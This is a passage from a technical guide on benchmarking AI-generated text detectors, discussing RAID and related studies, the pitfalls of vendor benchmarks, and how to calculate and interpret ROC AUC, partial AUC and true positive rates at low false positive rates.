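Once a detector is finished and its threshold is fixed, a new generator can change only the TPR, because the human texts stay the same. A new domain can also change the FPR. A school that looks only at the ROC AUC may therefore underestimate the risk of an unfamiliar domain, where the extra errors may fall on students who wrote their own work.

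### RAID

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang et al., 2024) varied generators and sampling settings on a much larger scale than earlier benchmarks. Its 14,971 human texts come from eight domains: scientific abstracts, book summaries, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia articles. Eleven generators each wrote new texts from the titles of the human texts. The generators were GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4, the chat version of Llama 2, and both the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, MPT-30B and Cohere's model.

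Every generator produced two versions of each human text, one with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and one with random sampling, which draws each token in proportion to its probability. The six open models produced two more by repeating both methods with a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse a token that has already appeared. Each human text therefore has 5 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 34 AI versions, for a total of 509,014. RAID also contains altered copies that test resistance to evasion, which bring it to about 6.3 million texts. The results below exclude the altered copies.

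The paper tested 12 detectors. Four were trained detectors, four were zero-shot detectors, and four were commercial products. For each one, Dugan and colleagues chose the threshold at which it flagged 5% of the human texts, and then measured the TPR. ZeroGPT couldn't get its FPR below 16.9%, so its results aren't comparable with the rest. These are the TPRs of five others, in percent:

| Detector | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral, base | Mistral, chat | MPT, base | MPT, chat | All 11 |
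|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | 98.2 | 89.9 | 71.0 | 95.5 | 58.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Binoculars | 99.6 | 91.9 | 62.3 | 91.7 | 45.2 | 70.8 | 79.6 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 96.1 | 73.9 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 73.6 |
| GPTZero | 99.4 | 97.1 | 28.9 | 95.6 | 24.8 | 85.9 | 66.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on GPT-2 | 53.7 | 33.8 | 47.6 | 60.5 | 52.6 | 41.6 | 56.7 |

Chat training seems to make text easier to detect. Binoculars caught 45.2% of texts by the base version of MPT and 70.8% of those by the chat version, which were generated with the same mix of settings. Across all 12 detectors and the three generators with both versions, the chat version was easier to detect in 33 of 36 comparisons. Binoculars caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts, but comparing ChatGPT with base MPT is a less fair test of chat training because the models also come from different families and half of MPT's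 texts were generated with a repetition penalty, which ChatGPT didn't offer.

The extra runs also affect the overall score in the last column. Open models supply 24 of every 34 AI texts, so they have 71% of the weight in that score. If every generator counted equally, Binoculars would score 83.4% instead of 79.6%.

Sampling settings also had a large effect. Detectors did better on greedy decoding than on random sampling, and the repetition penalty lowered the TPR by up to 38 points. At the extremes, Binoculars caught every news article that GPT-4 wrote with greedy decoding and 0.1% of those that Mistral wrote with random sampling and the penalty. Fast-DetectGPT went from 100% to zero between similar extremes. Both detectors depend on a generator's preference for likely words, which random sampling weakens and a repetition penalty can partly reverse. Originality.ai, a commercial product, also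 fell to 14% on the news articles that MPT wrote with greedy decoding and the penalty. A benchmark that doesn't state its sampling settings omits information that can affect results more than the choice of detector.

RAID includes examples of detectors struggling with new generators and with particular domains. A smaller RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 caught at least 95.9% of GPT-2's texts in each of five domains, but never more than 69.5% of ChatGPT's, so its trouble was with new generators. RADAR instead struggled with a domain, film reviews. It caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but only 0.4% of its film reviews, and it also did badly on reviews by other generators.

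### The leaderboard and its ageing generators

Developers have pushed scores on RAID's public leaderboard close to the maximum, and detectors trained on RAID also scored highly in a 2025 competition. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave nine teams the RAID training set and tested their detectors on new texts from the same generators and domains. The best entries, from Leidos and Pangram, caught 99.4% and 99.3% of the AI texts at an FPR of 5%. One of the Leidos detectors was a small RoBERTa model. Binoculars, which had no training on RAID, caught 79.0%. The competition set out to test whether a single detector can learn many generators and domains at once, and the results show that it can, but they don't show how well it would work on new generators or domains.

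More recent results are similar. Tabularis, which develops an open detector, reports a ROC AUC of 0.990 on RAID's hidden test labels, and about 70% of that detector's training texts came from RAID. Trinka (2026), which sells writing software, reports 0.999 on RAID's scientific abstracts and says it ranks first for academic text. Grammarly also says it ranked first. GPTZero calls itself the most accurate commercial detector, with a TPR of 95.7% at an FPR of 1%. These claims could all have been true, because they concern different categories and dates. But when several vendors are this close to the maximum score, their ranking is little help in choosing which detector to buy.

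RAID's generators are also old. The newest open one, Mistral 7B, came out in September 2023, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. GPTZero notes that its TPR rises above 99% when discontinued models such as GPT-3.5 are excluded. For a school in late 2026, RAID is now useful mainly for its comparisons of settings, domains and training stages.

Detectors trained on RAID can perform poorly on other collections. Sandhan and colleagues trained detectors on RAID and tested them on two others, CHEAT and M4. A plain BERT classifier had an FPR of 11.8% on RAID, 45.7% on the abstracts in CHEAT and 25.8% on M4. The paper's own detector had an accuracy of 97.8% on CHEAT but caught only 4% of the AI texts in M4. Sandhan and colleagues attribute this difference to style, since RAID contains scientific abstracts like those in CHEAT, while M4 includes informal text from Reddit. This explanation is incomplete because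 RAID also contains Reddit posts. M4 also differs from RAID in its generators, prompts and layout, and the test changed all of these at once.

### "Detecting the Machine"

In March 2026, Baidya and colleagues published a benchmark built on two sets of questions and answers. HC3 has answers by people and by ChatGPT. ELI5 has human answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and for this set the researchers had Mistral 7B write the AI answers. They trained detectors on each set and tested them on both. These are some of the ROC AUCs:

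| Detector | HC3 to HC3 | HC3 to ELI5 | ELI5 to ELI5 | ELI5 to HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.953 | 0.889 |
| Small convolutional network | 1.000 | 0.830 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| XGBoost on over 60 style features | 1.000 | 0.863 | 0.997 | 0.904 |
| Random forest on 22 style features | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.962 | 0.634 |

All the detectors lost accuracy on the set they weren't trained on. The paper reports losses of 5 to 30 points for every kind of detector, but RoBERTa lost only 2.5 and 3.4 points. For DeBERTa, the default threshold was a bigger problem than how it ranked the texts. After training on HC3, it labelled only 57% of ELI5 texts correctly. It scored nearly every AI answer close to 1, so the low accuracy implies that it also flagged about 85% of the human answers as AI.

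The change of generator from ChatGPT to Mistral may explain more of these losses than Baidya and colleagues suggest. They attribute the losses to the new domain, but the two domains overlap, since 69% of the questions in HC3 (16,153 of 23,363) come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5. Having Mistral answer the HC3 questions and ChatGPT answer the ELI5 questions would separate the two effects.

The next experiment did vary the generator alone. Five open models that the detectors had never seen, TinyLlama and others from the Llama and Qwen families, answered questions from both sets. The RoBERTa detector trained on HC3 kept a ROC AUC between 0.976 and 0.993 on the HC3 questions. This is good evidence that a detector can handle new generators within a familiar domain, at least when those generators are small chat models.

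DeBERTa appeared to fail on the ELI5 questions, with ROC AUCs between 0.499 and 0.607. The domain can't fully explain this, although the paper attributes the result to it. The same detector had scored 0.876 on ELI5 when Mistral wrote the answers, and the human answers came from the same collection both times. In a later experiment, it scored 0.525 even on unaltered AI answers from ELI5, which suggests a technical fault between the stages. The fault may be rounding, since the detector can't rank texts if most of their scores are so close to 1 that the computer stores them as equal.

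A builder can't decide which model families to hold out by measuring how far their texts lie from ChatGPT's in a model's internal representation. Baidya and colleagues tried three such distances, and with all three, generators closer to ChatGPT tended to cause larger losses, the opposite of what one would expect. The Qwen models were closest and caused the largest losses. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, and even that one is doubtful because it treats 25 results from five generators as independent.

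### When a model judges its own output

Baidya and colleagues also asked chat models directly whether a person or a machine had written a text. Mistral 7B had a ROC AUC between 0.363 and 0.540 on ELI5, where it had written the AI answers itself. The researchers conclude that a model can't reliably detect its own output.

The evidence for this is thin. The paper gives detailed results for the other models but none for Mistral. Mistral's lowest ROC AUC, 0.363, still reflects some signal, since reversing every answer would give 0.637. Llama 2 first scored between 0.363 and 0.705, which the researchers traced to a mistake in how they read its yes-or-no answers. After they corrected it, Llama 2 reached about 0.81. The same mistake could explain Mistral's result, since both models had the same lowest score.

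A fair test of whether language models are worse at detecting their own texts would have several models judge texts by all of them, and compare each model's accuracy on its own texts with the other judges' accuracy on the same texts. By contrast, a zero-shot detector that uses Mistral for scoring has an advantage on Mistral's texts, because a model assigns high probability to its own output. The benchmark's builder should list the model inside each detector and report results separately wherever that model is also a generator.

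### Why transfer succeeds or fails

In January 2026, *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* looked to grammar and vocabulary to explain how well detectors generalize. It used seven generators, four domains and six ways of prompting, and trained a RoBERTa detector and a DeBERTa detector on each of the 168 combinations. Each test changed the generator, the domain or the prompt and kept the other two fixed. Detectors were almost perfect on the combination they were trained on. Those trained on abstracts had an accuracy as low as 57% on news, and those trained on text by Qwen or Solar did poorly on text by Llama. The hardest prompt showed the generator three human-written examples. Accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when this prompt was used only in training or only in testing.

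The study then measured 80 linguistic features, such as the share of past-tense verbs. For each feature $f$ it calculated how much the gap between human and AI text changed from training to testing:

$$\Delta_f=\left(f^{\text{train}}_{\text{human}}-f^{\text{train}}_{\text{AI}}\right)-\left(f^{\text{test}}_{\text{human}}-f^{\text{test}}_{\text{AI}}\right)$$

If people use the past tense for 6% of words and the training generator uses it for 4%, the gap is 2 points. If the test generator uses it for 1%, the gap is 5 points and $\Delta_f$ is −3. A detector that learned to rely on verb tense might behave differently on the test generator.

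For new generators, DeBERTa's accuracy correlated most strongly with the past tense, at 0.416, which accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. For RoBERTa, the strongest correlation was with the pronoun "it", at 0.385, so two detectors trained on the same texts seem to depend on different features. Several features remained significant for new generators after a strict correction for testing so many, but none did for new domains, where the losses were largest.

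The correlation may miss real effects because $\Delta_f$ can be positive or negative, and a large change in either direction might harm a detector. If −3 and +3 lower the accuracy equally, the correlation can be zero. Picking the best of 80 features also produces high correlations by chance. Each pairing of generator and domain has only 36 combinations of training and test prompt, so the best of 80 unrelated features would typically reach a correlation of about 0.4. The study found correlations above 0.7 in some pairings, such as for the number of short sentences in Llama's reviews, and these are more convincing.

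The results can still help a builder diagnose a failure, although correlations alone can't establish the cause. If a detector does badly on a new generator whose use of tenses or pronouns is unusual, the builder can test whether this style caused the failure by having a known generator write in it.

### What a commercial detector has seen

This is harder to apply to commercial products, whose training texts are usually private. GPTZero says that it does not "prioritize some of the domains and LLMs from RAID" in training, which could mean that it excludes them or that it includes them in smaller amounts. The statement doesn't cover RAID's other domains and LLMs.

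Dugan and colleagues suggest using a detector's results to infer which models generated its training texts. In 2024, GPTZero did very well on ChatGPT and GPT-4 and poorly on GPT-2 and the base version of Mistral, so its training texts probably came from chat models like the first two. This kind of inference is risky because base models are harder to detect anyway. Binoculars was not trained on text from any of these generators, yet its results showed a milder version of the same pattern.

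Release dates give firmer evidence of whether a detector trained on a model's text. If a vendor released a detector version in January and a language model came out in March, that version can't have trained on the model's text. It may have trained on text from the model's predecessors, so the dates show that the model version is new to the detector, but not that the model family is. The benchmark builder has to record the exact detector version and needs the vendor's assurance that it didn't change between its release and the test. If neither dates nor documents show whether the detector trained on a model's text, the results table should list the model as "unknown", because "unseen" would give the vendor credit for detecting a new model without evidence that it was new to the detector.

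### Hidden labels and declarations of training data

To protect its test, RAID publishes 10% of its texts without labels, and developers submit their detectors' scores for these texts. According to RAID's project page, a program then compares the scores with the hidden labels and posts the result. The leaderboard also lists detectors separately if their developers say they trained them on RAID.

Hidden labels stop developers from training on the answers, but the texts are public. RAID's human texts came from public collections, so a developer could identify human texts in the test set by searching those collections. Repeated submissions can also inflate a developer's score. If a developer submits 20 equally good variants to a test with 500 AI texts, and each has a true TPR of 95%, the best will score about 96.8% by luck, assuming independent errors. Limiting submissions reduces this effect.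 Keeping the texts secret as well is safer, but then the organisers have to run every detector themselves, and a vendor whose detector runs on its own servers will still receive the texts.

The declarations depend on developers' honesty and on the questions on the form. "Trained on RAID" doesn't cover a developer who generated new texts with RAID's 11 models and the same kinds of prompt. A better form would require developers to list the generators and versions used in training, the sources of the human texts, the data used to choose thresholds, and any model that the detector uses for scoring. Dugan and colleagues expect developers to adapt to a public benchmark even without training on it, by keeping whatever raises the score. A benchmark builder should therefore keep at least one model family and one text domain out of everything released, including the description of the test.

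### Detectors that win on their makers' benchmarks

Vendors also build their own benchmarks. *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, by Adam and Cui, compares GPTZero with four competitors on texts by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. The benchmark has 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts in each of four domains. GPTZero comes first with an average TPR of 99.6%, compared with 95.7% for Pangram, and both have FPRs of about 0.1%.

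The page is more open than most. It names the version of every detector except Grammarly's, publishes the individual predictions and explains how "mixed" verdicts were converted to AI labels. But the human texts come from GPTZero's own database, though the company says it took steps to keep them out of training. If so, its detector hasn't seen these texts, but it has probably seen others from the same sources. Competitors don't have this familiarity with the database. Outsiders also have to request access to the texts for three of the four domains.

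A company can tilt a comparison toward its own product through reasonable choices, without being dishonest. GPTZero accepts texts from 250 characters, and the benchmark uses that minimum even though some competitors recommend longer texts. Most of GPTZero's lead over Pangram comes from product reviews, which are often short and informal. GPTZero caught 99.0% of the AI texts in that category, and Pangram caught 86.6%. Without the reviews, their averages would be 99.8% and 98.7%. The difference matters to a site that screens reviews but is of little concern to a university.

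Academic researchers have the same conflict when they introduce a detector and a dataset together. *READER* reports that its detector beats others by 5 to 35 points on its own dataset. Its test on unseen generators is stronger evidence because it follows a procedure Bao and colleagues set earlier. Anyone in this position can likewise add a benchmark that someone else designed, or let an outside group choose the held-out generators after the detector is final.

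Independent tests avoid the conflict, but they still have to choose which verdicts count as detections. Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai at their default settings and counted only a plain "AI" verdict. Adam and Cui also counted "mixed" verdicts. Before comparing two such tests, a reader should recalculate both results with the same rule, which is possible if the builders publish every verdict.

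## Calculating and interpreting ROC AUC

A count of verdicts depends on each detector's threshold and on which verdicts count as detections. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC) avoids both choices because it uses only the order of the detector scores.

### From scores to a curve

Suppose a detector gives four human texts scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and four AI texts scores of 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The ROC curve starts at a threshold above every score, where the detector flags nothing. As the threshold falls, the detector flags one more text at a time. Each AI text it flags raises the TPR by 0.25, and each human text it flags raises the FPR by 0.25.

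| Threshold | Newly flagged text | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | AI | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | AI | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | human | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | AI | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | human | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | AI | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | human | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | human | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis. Here the curve is a staircase, and the area under it consists of four columns, one for each human text. Each column is 0.25 wide, and their heights are 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.75 + 1 + 1) = 0.8125.

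Counting pairs gives the same number. Four human and four AI texts make 16 pairs. The AI texts at 0.9 and 0.7 each outscore all four human texts, the one at 0.5 outscores three, and the one at 0.35 outscores two. That makes 13 pairs in the right order, and 13/16 is 0.8125. The two methods agree because the height of each column is the share of AI texts that outscore that column's human text. For $n_A$ AI texts with scores $a_i$ and $n_H$ human texts with scores $h_j$, the general formula is

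$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_A n_H}\sum_{i=1}^{n_A}\sum_{j=1}^{n_H}\left[\mathbf{1}(a_i>h_j)+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}(a_i=h_j)\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists and stressed that it holds whatever the distribution of the scores. Pooling several domains adds pairs whose two texts come from different domains, so the pooled area usually differs from the average of the separate ones.

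### Tied scores

A tie counts as half a correct pair. If the AI text that scored 0.5 had scored 0.6, it would tie with a human text, and the area would be 13.5/16, or 0.84. Ties matter most when a detector uses few distinct scores. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated 109 CT images on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Counting pairs gave an area of 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911.

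If a detector returns only two values, the area under the ROC curve reduces to (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. This seems to have happened to GPTZero in the study by Jabarian and Imas that BFI summarised. With 200 human and 200 AI reviews, a two-valued score can only produce areas that are multiples of 1/400, or 0.0025, and GPTZero's areas on Amazon reviews include 0.9625 and 0.9775. Across the study's six genres and four generators, 23 of GPTZero's 24 results fit the same pattern, adjusted for the number of texts. Jabarian and Imas recommend Originality.ai over GPTZero to users who want the highest ROC AUC, but part of that lead may come from Originality.ai's finer scores.

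Benchmark builders should report how many distinct scores each detector gave. If a vendor returns only labels, comparing TPR and FPR directly is fairer than comparing AUC.

### What speaks for the measure

ROC AUC requires no threshold, which helps when users have not chosen one or will choose different ones. It also makes detectors with different scales comparable, because it depends only on the order in which a detector's scores rank the texts. For example, Fast-DetectGPT's score is a number of standard deviations, while Pangram's runs from 0 to 1. Hand (2009) mainly criticizes the measure in *Measuring classifier performance*, but grants that it is objective, since researchers with the same data get the same result without choosing any settings.

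Another advantage is that the area, like the TPR and FPR, doesn't depend on the share of AI texts in the test. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, does depend on it, and so does F1. Take a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and compare it with a useless program that flags everything:

| Test set | Detector's precision | Detector's F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
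| 100 AI, 900 human | 66.7% | 76.6% | 18.2% |
| 500 AI, 500 human | 94.7% | 92.3% | 66.7% |
| 900 AI, 100 human | 99.4% | 94.5% | 94.7% |

The detector is the same in every row, yet its F1 ranges from 76.6% to 94.5%. In the last row, the useless program has a higher F1 than the detector. Many benchmarks have several AI versions of each human text, so F1 scores from two benchmarks are rarely comparable.

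Users want to know a detector's precision, but the precision measured on a benchmark applies to them only if the benchmark has the same share of AI texts as their own material. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) gives the example of a fraud detector that is right about 99% of fraudulent transactions and 99% of legitimate ones. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of the detector's flags are wrong. On a benchmark with equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate transactions, its precision would be 99%.

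### Values below 0.5

A ROC AUC clearly below 0.5, the value expected from guessing, means that the detector tends to rank the classes backwards, scoring human texts higher than AI texts.

An AUC below 0.5 sometimes results only from the direction of the scale. Perplexity is lower for more predictable text, so using it unchanged as a detector score gives human texts the higher scores, as Baidya and colleagues found. A likelihood score can also reverse the ranking even when the scale is correct. For example, a model asked to make a paragraph more vivid may replace common words with rarer ones, making the revision look less predictable than its source. Fast-DetectGPT's AUC of 0.45 on rewritten news may be a mild case of this.

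Reversing the sign of a detector's scores turns an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7, as Hand notes of reversing predictions. But the builder knows which way to read the scores only from the test labels, which a user with unlabelled texts doesn't have. If the builder reverses the sign whenever the AUC is below 0.5, no result can fall below 0.5, so chance deviations in either direction count in the detector's favour.

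Reversing the sign separately in each cell makes this worse. In cells with 50 human and 50 AI texts, a detector that guesses at random would have an average ROC AUC of about 0.55 after the reversals. In the study by Jabarian and Imas, the open RoBERTa detector's ROC AUC was below 0.5 on news by all four generators and on résumés by three of them, and above 0.5 everywhere else. Its average over the 24 combinations is 0.56. Reversing the seven low values would raise the average to 0.61, although the detector would be no better. A user would also have to know which model wrote a résumé before deciding how to read its score, because the ranking was reversed for GPT-4.1 and both Claude models but not for Gemini.

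The builder should fix the direction before looking at any test labels. For most zero-shot detectors the theory behind the score settles it. Otherwise, the builder can choose the direction on labelled texts that share no sources with the test set, and then use it in every cell. Values below 0.5 stay in the results table as they are, because they tell users where a detector is misleading. If a developer wants to exploit a reversal, the new version needs a test on new texts. (Audits for misleading clues are an exception, since a clue in either direction matters there.)

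### How uncertain the figure is

Another sample of texts would give a slightly different area. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error of an area $A$ is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_A-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_H-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_A n_H}}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random AI texts both outscore the same random human text, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random AI text outscores two random human texts. A builder can estimate both from the scores or use the approximations $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$. The approximations assume a particular distribution of scores, but Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions gave similar standard errors. They also found that for areas above 0.8 the approximations slightly overestimate the standard error.

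For an area of 0.90 from 150 human and 150 AI texts, $Q_1$ is 0.818 and $Q_2$ is 0.853. The numerator is then 0.09 + 149 × 0.0082 + 149 × 0.0426 = 7.66. Dividing by 22,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.018. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the area, from about 0.86 to 0.94. A detector that scores 0.92 on a similar sample is not clearly better.

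Treating the 22,500 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.002, which is far too small because one oddly scored human text affects 150 pairs. Precision depends on the number of texts, and halving the standard error takes about four times as many texts.

The formula has two weaknesses in this field. It gives a symmetric interval, but the true uncertainty is lopsided when the area is close to 1, so the interval can include impossible values above 1. With 150 texts in each class, the interval for an area of 0.995 would reach 1.003. The formula also assumes that all texts are independent, which they aren't if ten AI versions come from the same source text.

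A bootstrap handles both problems. The builder draws a new sample of the same size from the test texts, with replacement, recalculates the area, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the recalculated areas. If texts share sources, the builder draws source texts instead of individual texts and includes every version of each one drawn. Baidya and colleagues used 1,000 resamples to get an interval of 0.887 to 0.943 for a BERT detector that scored 0.917 on text by a small Qwen model. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives nearly the same interval.

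### Comparing two detectors on the same texts

Detecting a small difference in AUC between two detectors takes many texts. According to Hanley and McNeil's tables, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.90 and 0.925 requires 960 human and 960 AI texts for each detector, if each is tested on its own sample. Testing both on the same texts requires fewer, because an unusual human essay is likely to raise both detectors' scores, so their errors partly cancel in the difference. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (Hanley and McNeil, 1983) accounts for this correlation but assumes normally distributed scores. *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) introduced a test that does not need that assumption.

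DeLong's test starts from the share of human texts that each AI text outscores. In the example with eight texts, these shares are 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, and their average is the area. For two detectors, the builder calculates this share under each detector and takes the difference, text by text. The builder then does the same for each human text, using the share of AI texts that outscore it. If $s_A^2$ and $s_H^2$ are the variances of the differences among the AI texts and among the human texts, the standard error of the difference between the two areas is

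$$SE_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_H^2}{n_H}}$$

Suppose two detectors have AUCs of 0.90 and 0.93 on the same 150 human and 150 AI texts, and the differences have standard deviations of 0.12 among AI texts and 0.11 among human texts. The standard error of the difference in AUC is then 0.013, so the lead of 0.03 is 2.3 standard errors. If the detectors were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. If each detector were tested on a separate sample of the same size, the standard error would be 0.024 and the lead would be unconvincing.

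DeLong's test also assumes that the texts are independent. If several versions share a source, the builder should instead bootstrap the difference by source text. Comparing many detectors can also produce apparent differences by chance. Twelve detectors make 66 pairs, so about three pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level even if all the detectors were equally good.

### What the area leaves out

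A detector with a high ROC AUC can still be poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance that the text is AI text. Baidya and colleagues tested a perplexity detector based on the small model GPT-Neo-125M, which had a ROC AUC of 0.90 on ELI5 answers. After conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.99 for AI answers and 0.96 for human ones. Someone who read those scores as probabilities would wrongly accuse nearly every human writer of using AI.

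The area also doesn't reflect how harmful each kind of error is. In the example with eight texts, the area is 0.81 regardless of which threshold a user chooses. A threshold of 0.7 produces two missed AI texts and no false flags, and a threshold of 0.35 produces two false flags and no misses. A school that considers a false accusation nine times as bad as a miss would give the first threshold a penalty of 2 and the second a penalty of 18, so it would prefer the first. A site that filters spam might weigh the errors the other way and prefer the second.

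The area also doesn't show where on the curve a detector does well. Two detectors with equal areas can catch very different shares of AI texts at an FPR of 1%. If two detectors' curves cross, the one with the larger area may be worse at nearly every threshold anyone would use. Hand argues that crossing is common because people tend to compare classifiers of similar quality. He cites a study of ten datasets, only one of which had a single classifier that was best along the whole curve.

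### Hand's objection and the replies

Hand's main objection goes deeper than crossing curves. Let $c$, between 0 and 1, be the cost of a false positive, and let $1-c$ be the cost of a miss. If $\pi_H$ and $\pi_A$ are the shares of human and AI texts, the average cost per text at a threshold $t$ is

$$L(c,t)=c\,\pi_H\,\text{FPR}(t)+(1-c)\,\pi_A\,(1-\text{TPR}(t))$$

For a calibrated detector, setting the threshold to $c$ minimizes the expected loss. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, $c$ is 0.9, and it makes sense to flag only texts with at least a 90% chance of being AI. Users rarely know $c$ exactly, so an evaluator could average the minimum expected loss over a range of plausible values. Hand showed that $2\pi_H\pi_A(1-\text{AUC})$ is such an average, but it weights each value of $c$ according to the detector's own distribution of scores.

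For example, if a calibrated detector gives half the texts a score of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, its ROC AUC reflects situations in which one kind of error is nine times as bad as the other. For a detector whose scores are all 0.4 or 0.6, the ratio is only 1.5. But how much worse a school considers a false accusation than a missed AI-generated text doesn't depend on which detector it buys. Hand likens comparing detectors by ROC AUC to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights.

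Hand's H-measure, an alternative to ROC AUC, uses the same distribution of misclassification costs for every detector. It is the fraction by which a detector reduces the average cost, compared with having no information about authorship.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem arises only if users always choose the best threshold for their costs. They consider this assumption too optimistic, since the best threshold on one set of texts may not be the best on the next. Suppose instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen test text and that all values of $c$ are equally likely. If the classes are the same size, and costs are scaled so that the expected cost equals the error rate when both kinds of error cost the same, then the expected cost for every detector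 is $(1-\text{AUC})/2+1/4$. Even a perfect ranking has an expected cost of 0.25 because a random threshold is often a bad one. Flach and colleagues also argue that Hand's choice of cost distribution is arbitrary, and that the H-measure is a variation on an existing measure, the area under the cost curve.

In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...?*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) restated the objection without referring to costs. They also described a case in which it doesn't apply. If a journal can investigate only a fixed share of its submissions, it will flag the highest-scoring ones, so the threshold should depend on the detector's scores. ROC AUC is then coherent, but it gives equal weight to every share the journal might investigate, from almost none to almost all.

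The later *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021) accepts the derivation by Flach and colleagues but rejects the equal weights for the same reason. For example, someone screening for a very rare disease would never want to flag 90% of the population.

Both sides of the dispute accept ROC AUC as a measure of how well scores separate or rank two classes. A benchmark can use it for that, for instance to find the domains in which a detector ranks texts poorly. The objection matters when a school uses AUC to choose a detector, because the school will work at a very low FPR and random thresholds describe its situation poorly.

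The H-measure would need adjusting for the school too, because its default setting, as the 2021 paper defines it, treats errors on the rarer class as more serious. That suits fraud detection. If 10% of the texts are AI texts, the most heavily weighted value of $c$ is 0.1, at which a miss counts nine times as much as a false accusation. A benchmark for schools would have to replace the default with a distribution that favours high values of $c$, and publish that distribution.

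### Partial AUC

A simpler remedy is to measure only the part of the curve that users care about. Partial AUC is the area under the curve up to a chosen FPR, $u$. Dividing it by $u$ gives the average TPR over that range. In the example with eight texts and $u$ = 0.25, the partial area is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and the average TPR is 0.5. In terms of pairs, this compares the AI texts only with the highest-scoring quarter of the human texts. In the example, that quarter is the single text at 0.6, and two of the four AI texts score higher.

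Papers and software report partial AUC in different forms. A common one rescales it so that guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1:

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{\text{pAUC}-u^2/2}{u-u^2/2}\right)$$

The example then scores 0.71. The same detector can have a partial AUC of 0.125, 0.5 or 0.71 depending on the form, so a benchmark has to state which form it uses and the value of $u$. Builders should also choose $u$ before seeing the results, because the choice can change the ranking of detectors whose curves cross.

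Partial AUC discards most of the human texts, so it needs a larger sample. With 150 human texts and $u$ = 0.05, the result depends on the seven or eight with the highest scores. With $u$ = 0.01, it depends on one or two, and a single mislabelled essay could determine which detector ranks first.

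## Measuring detection at low false positive rates

A school that accepts false flags on at most 1% of its students' own essays needs to know how many AI texts a detector will catch within that limit. To measure this, a benchmark builder finds the threshold at which the detector flags 1% of the human texts, then measures the share of AI texts that score at or above it. This share is the true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR), or the height of the ROC curve at that FPR. Tufts and colleagues argued for this measure in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024). They tested popular detectors on unfamiliar domains and generators, and found TPRs at 1% FPR as low as 0% in some settings.

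### Three detectors with the same ROC AUC

Two detectors with the same ROC AUC can differ widely at a low FPR. Suppose human scores have a normal distribution with mean $\mu_H$ and standard deviation $\sigma_H$, and AI scores have one with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$. The TPR at an FPR of $f$ is then

$$\text{TPR}(f)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_H-\sigma_H z_f}{\sigma_A}\right)$$

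where $z_f$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $f$. For an FPR of 1%, $z_f$ is 2.33.

If human and AI scores are normally distributed, a ROC AUC of 0.95 requires their means to be $1.645\sqrt{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_A^2}$ apart. If both standard deviations are 1, the means are 2.33 apart. The threshold for a 1% FPR is then at the AI mean, so the TPR is 50%. If the human standard deviation is 2 instead, the means are 3.68 apart, but the threshold is 4.65 above the human mean and the TPR is only 16%. If the AI standard deviation is 2 and the human one is 1, the means are again 3.68 apart, but the threshold is 2.33 above the human mean and the TPR is 75%.

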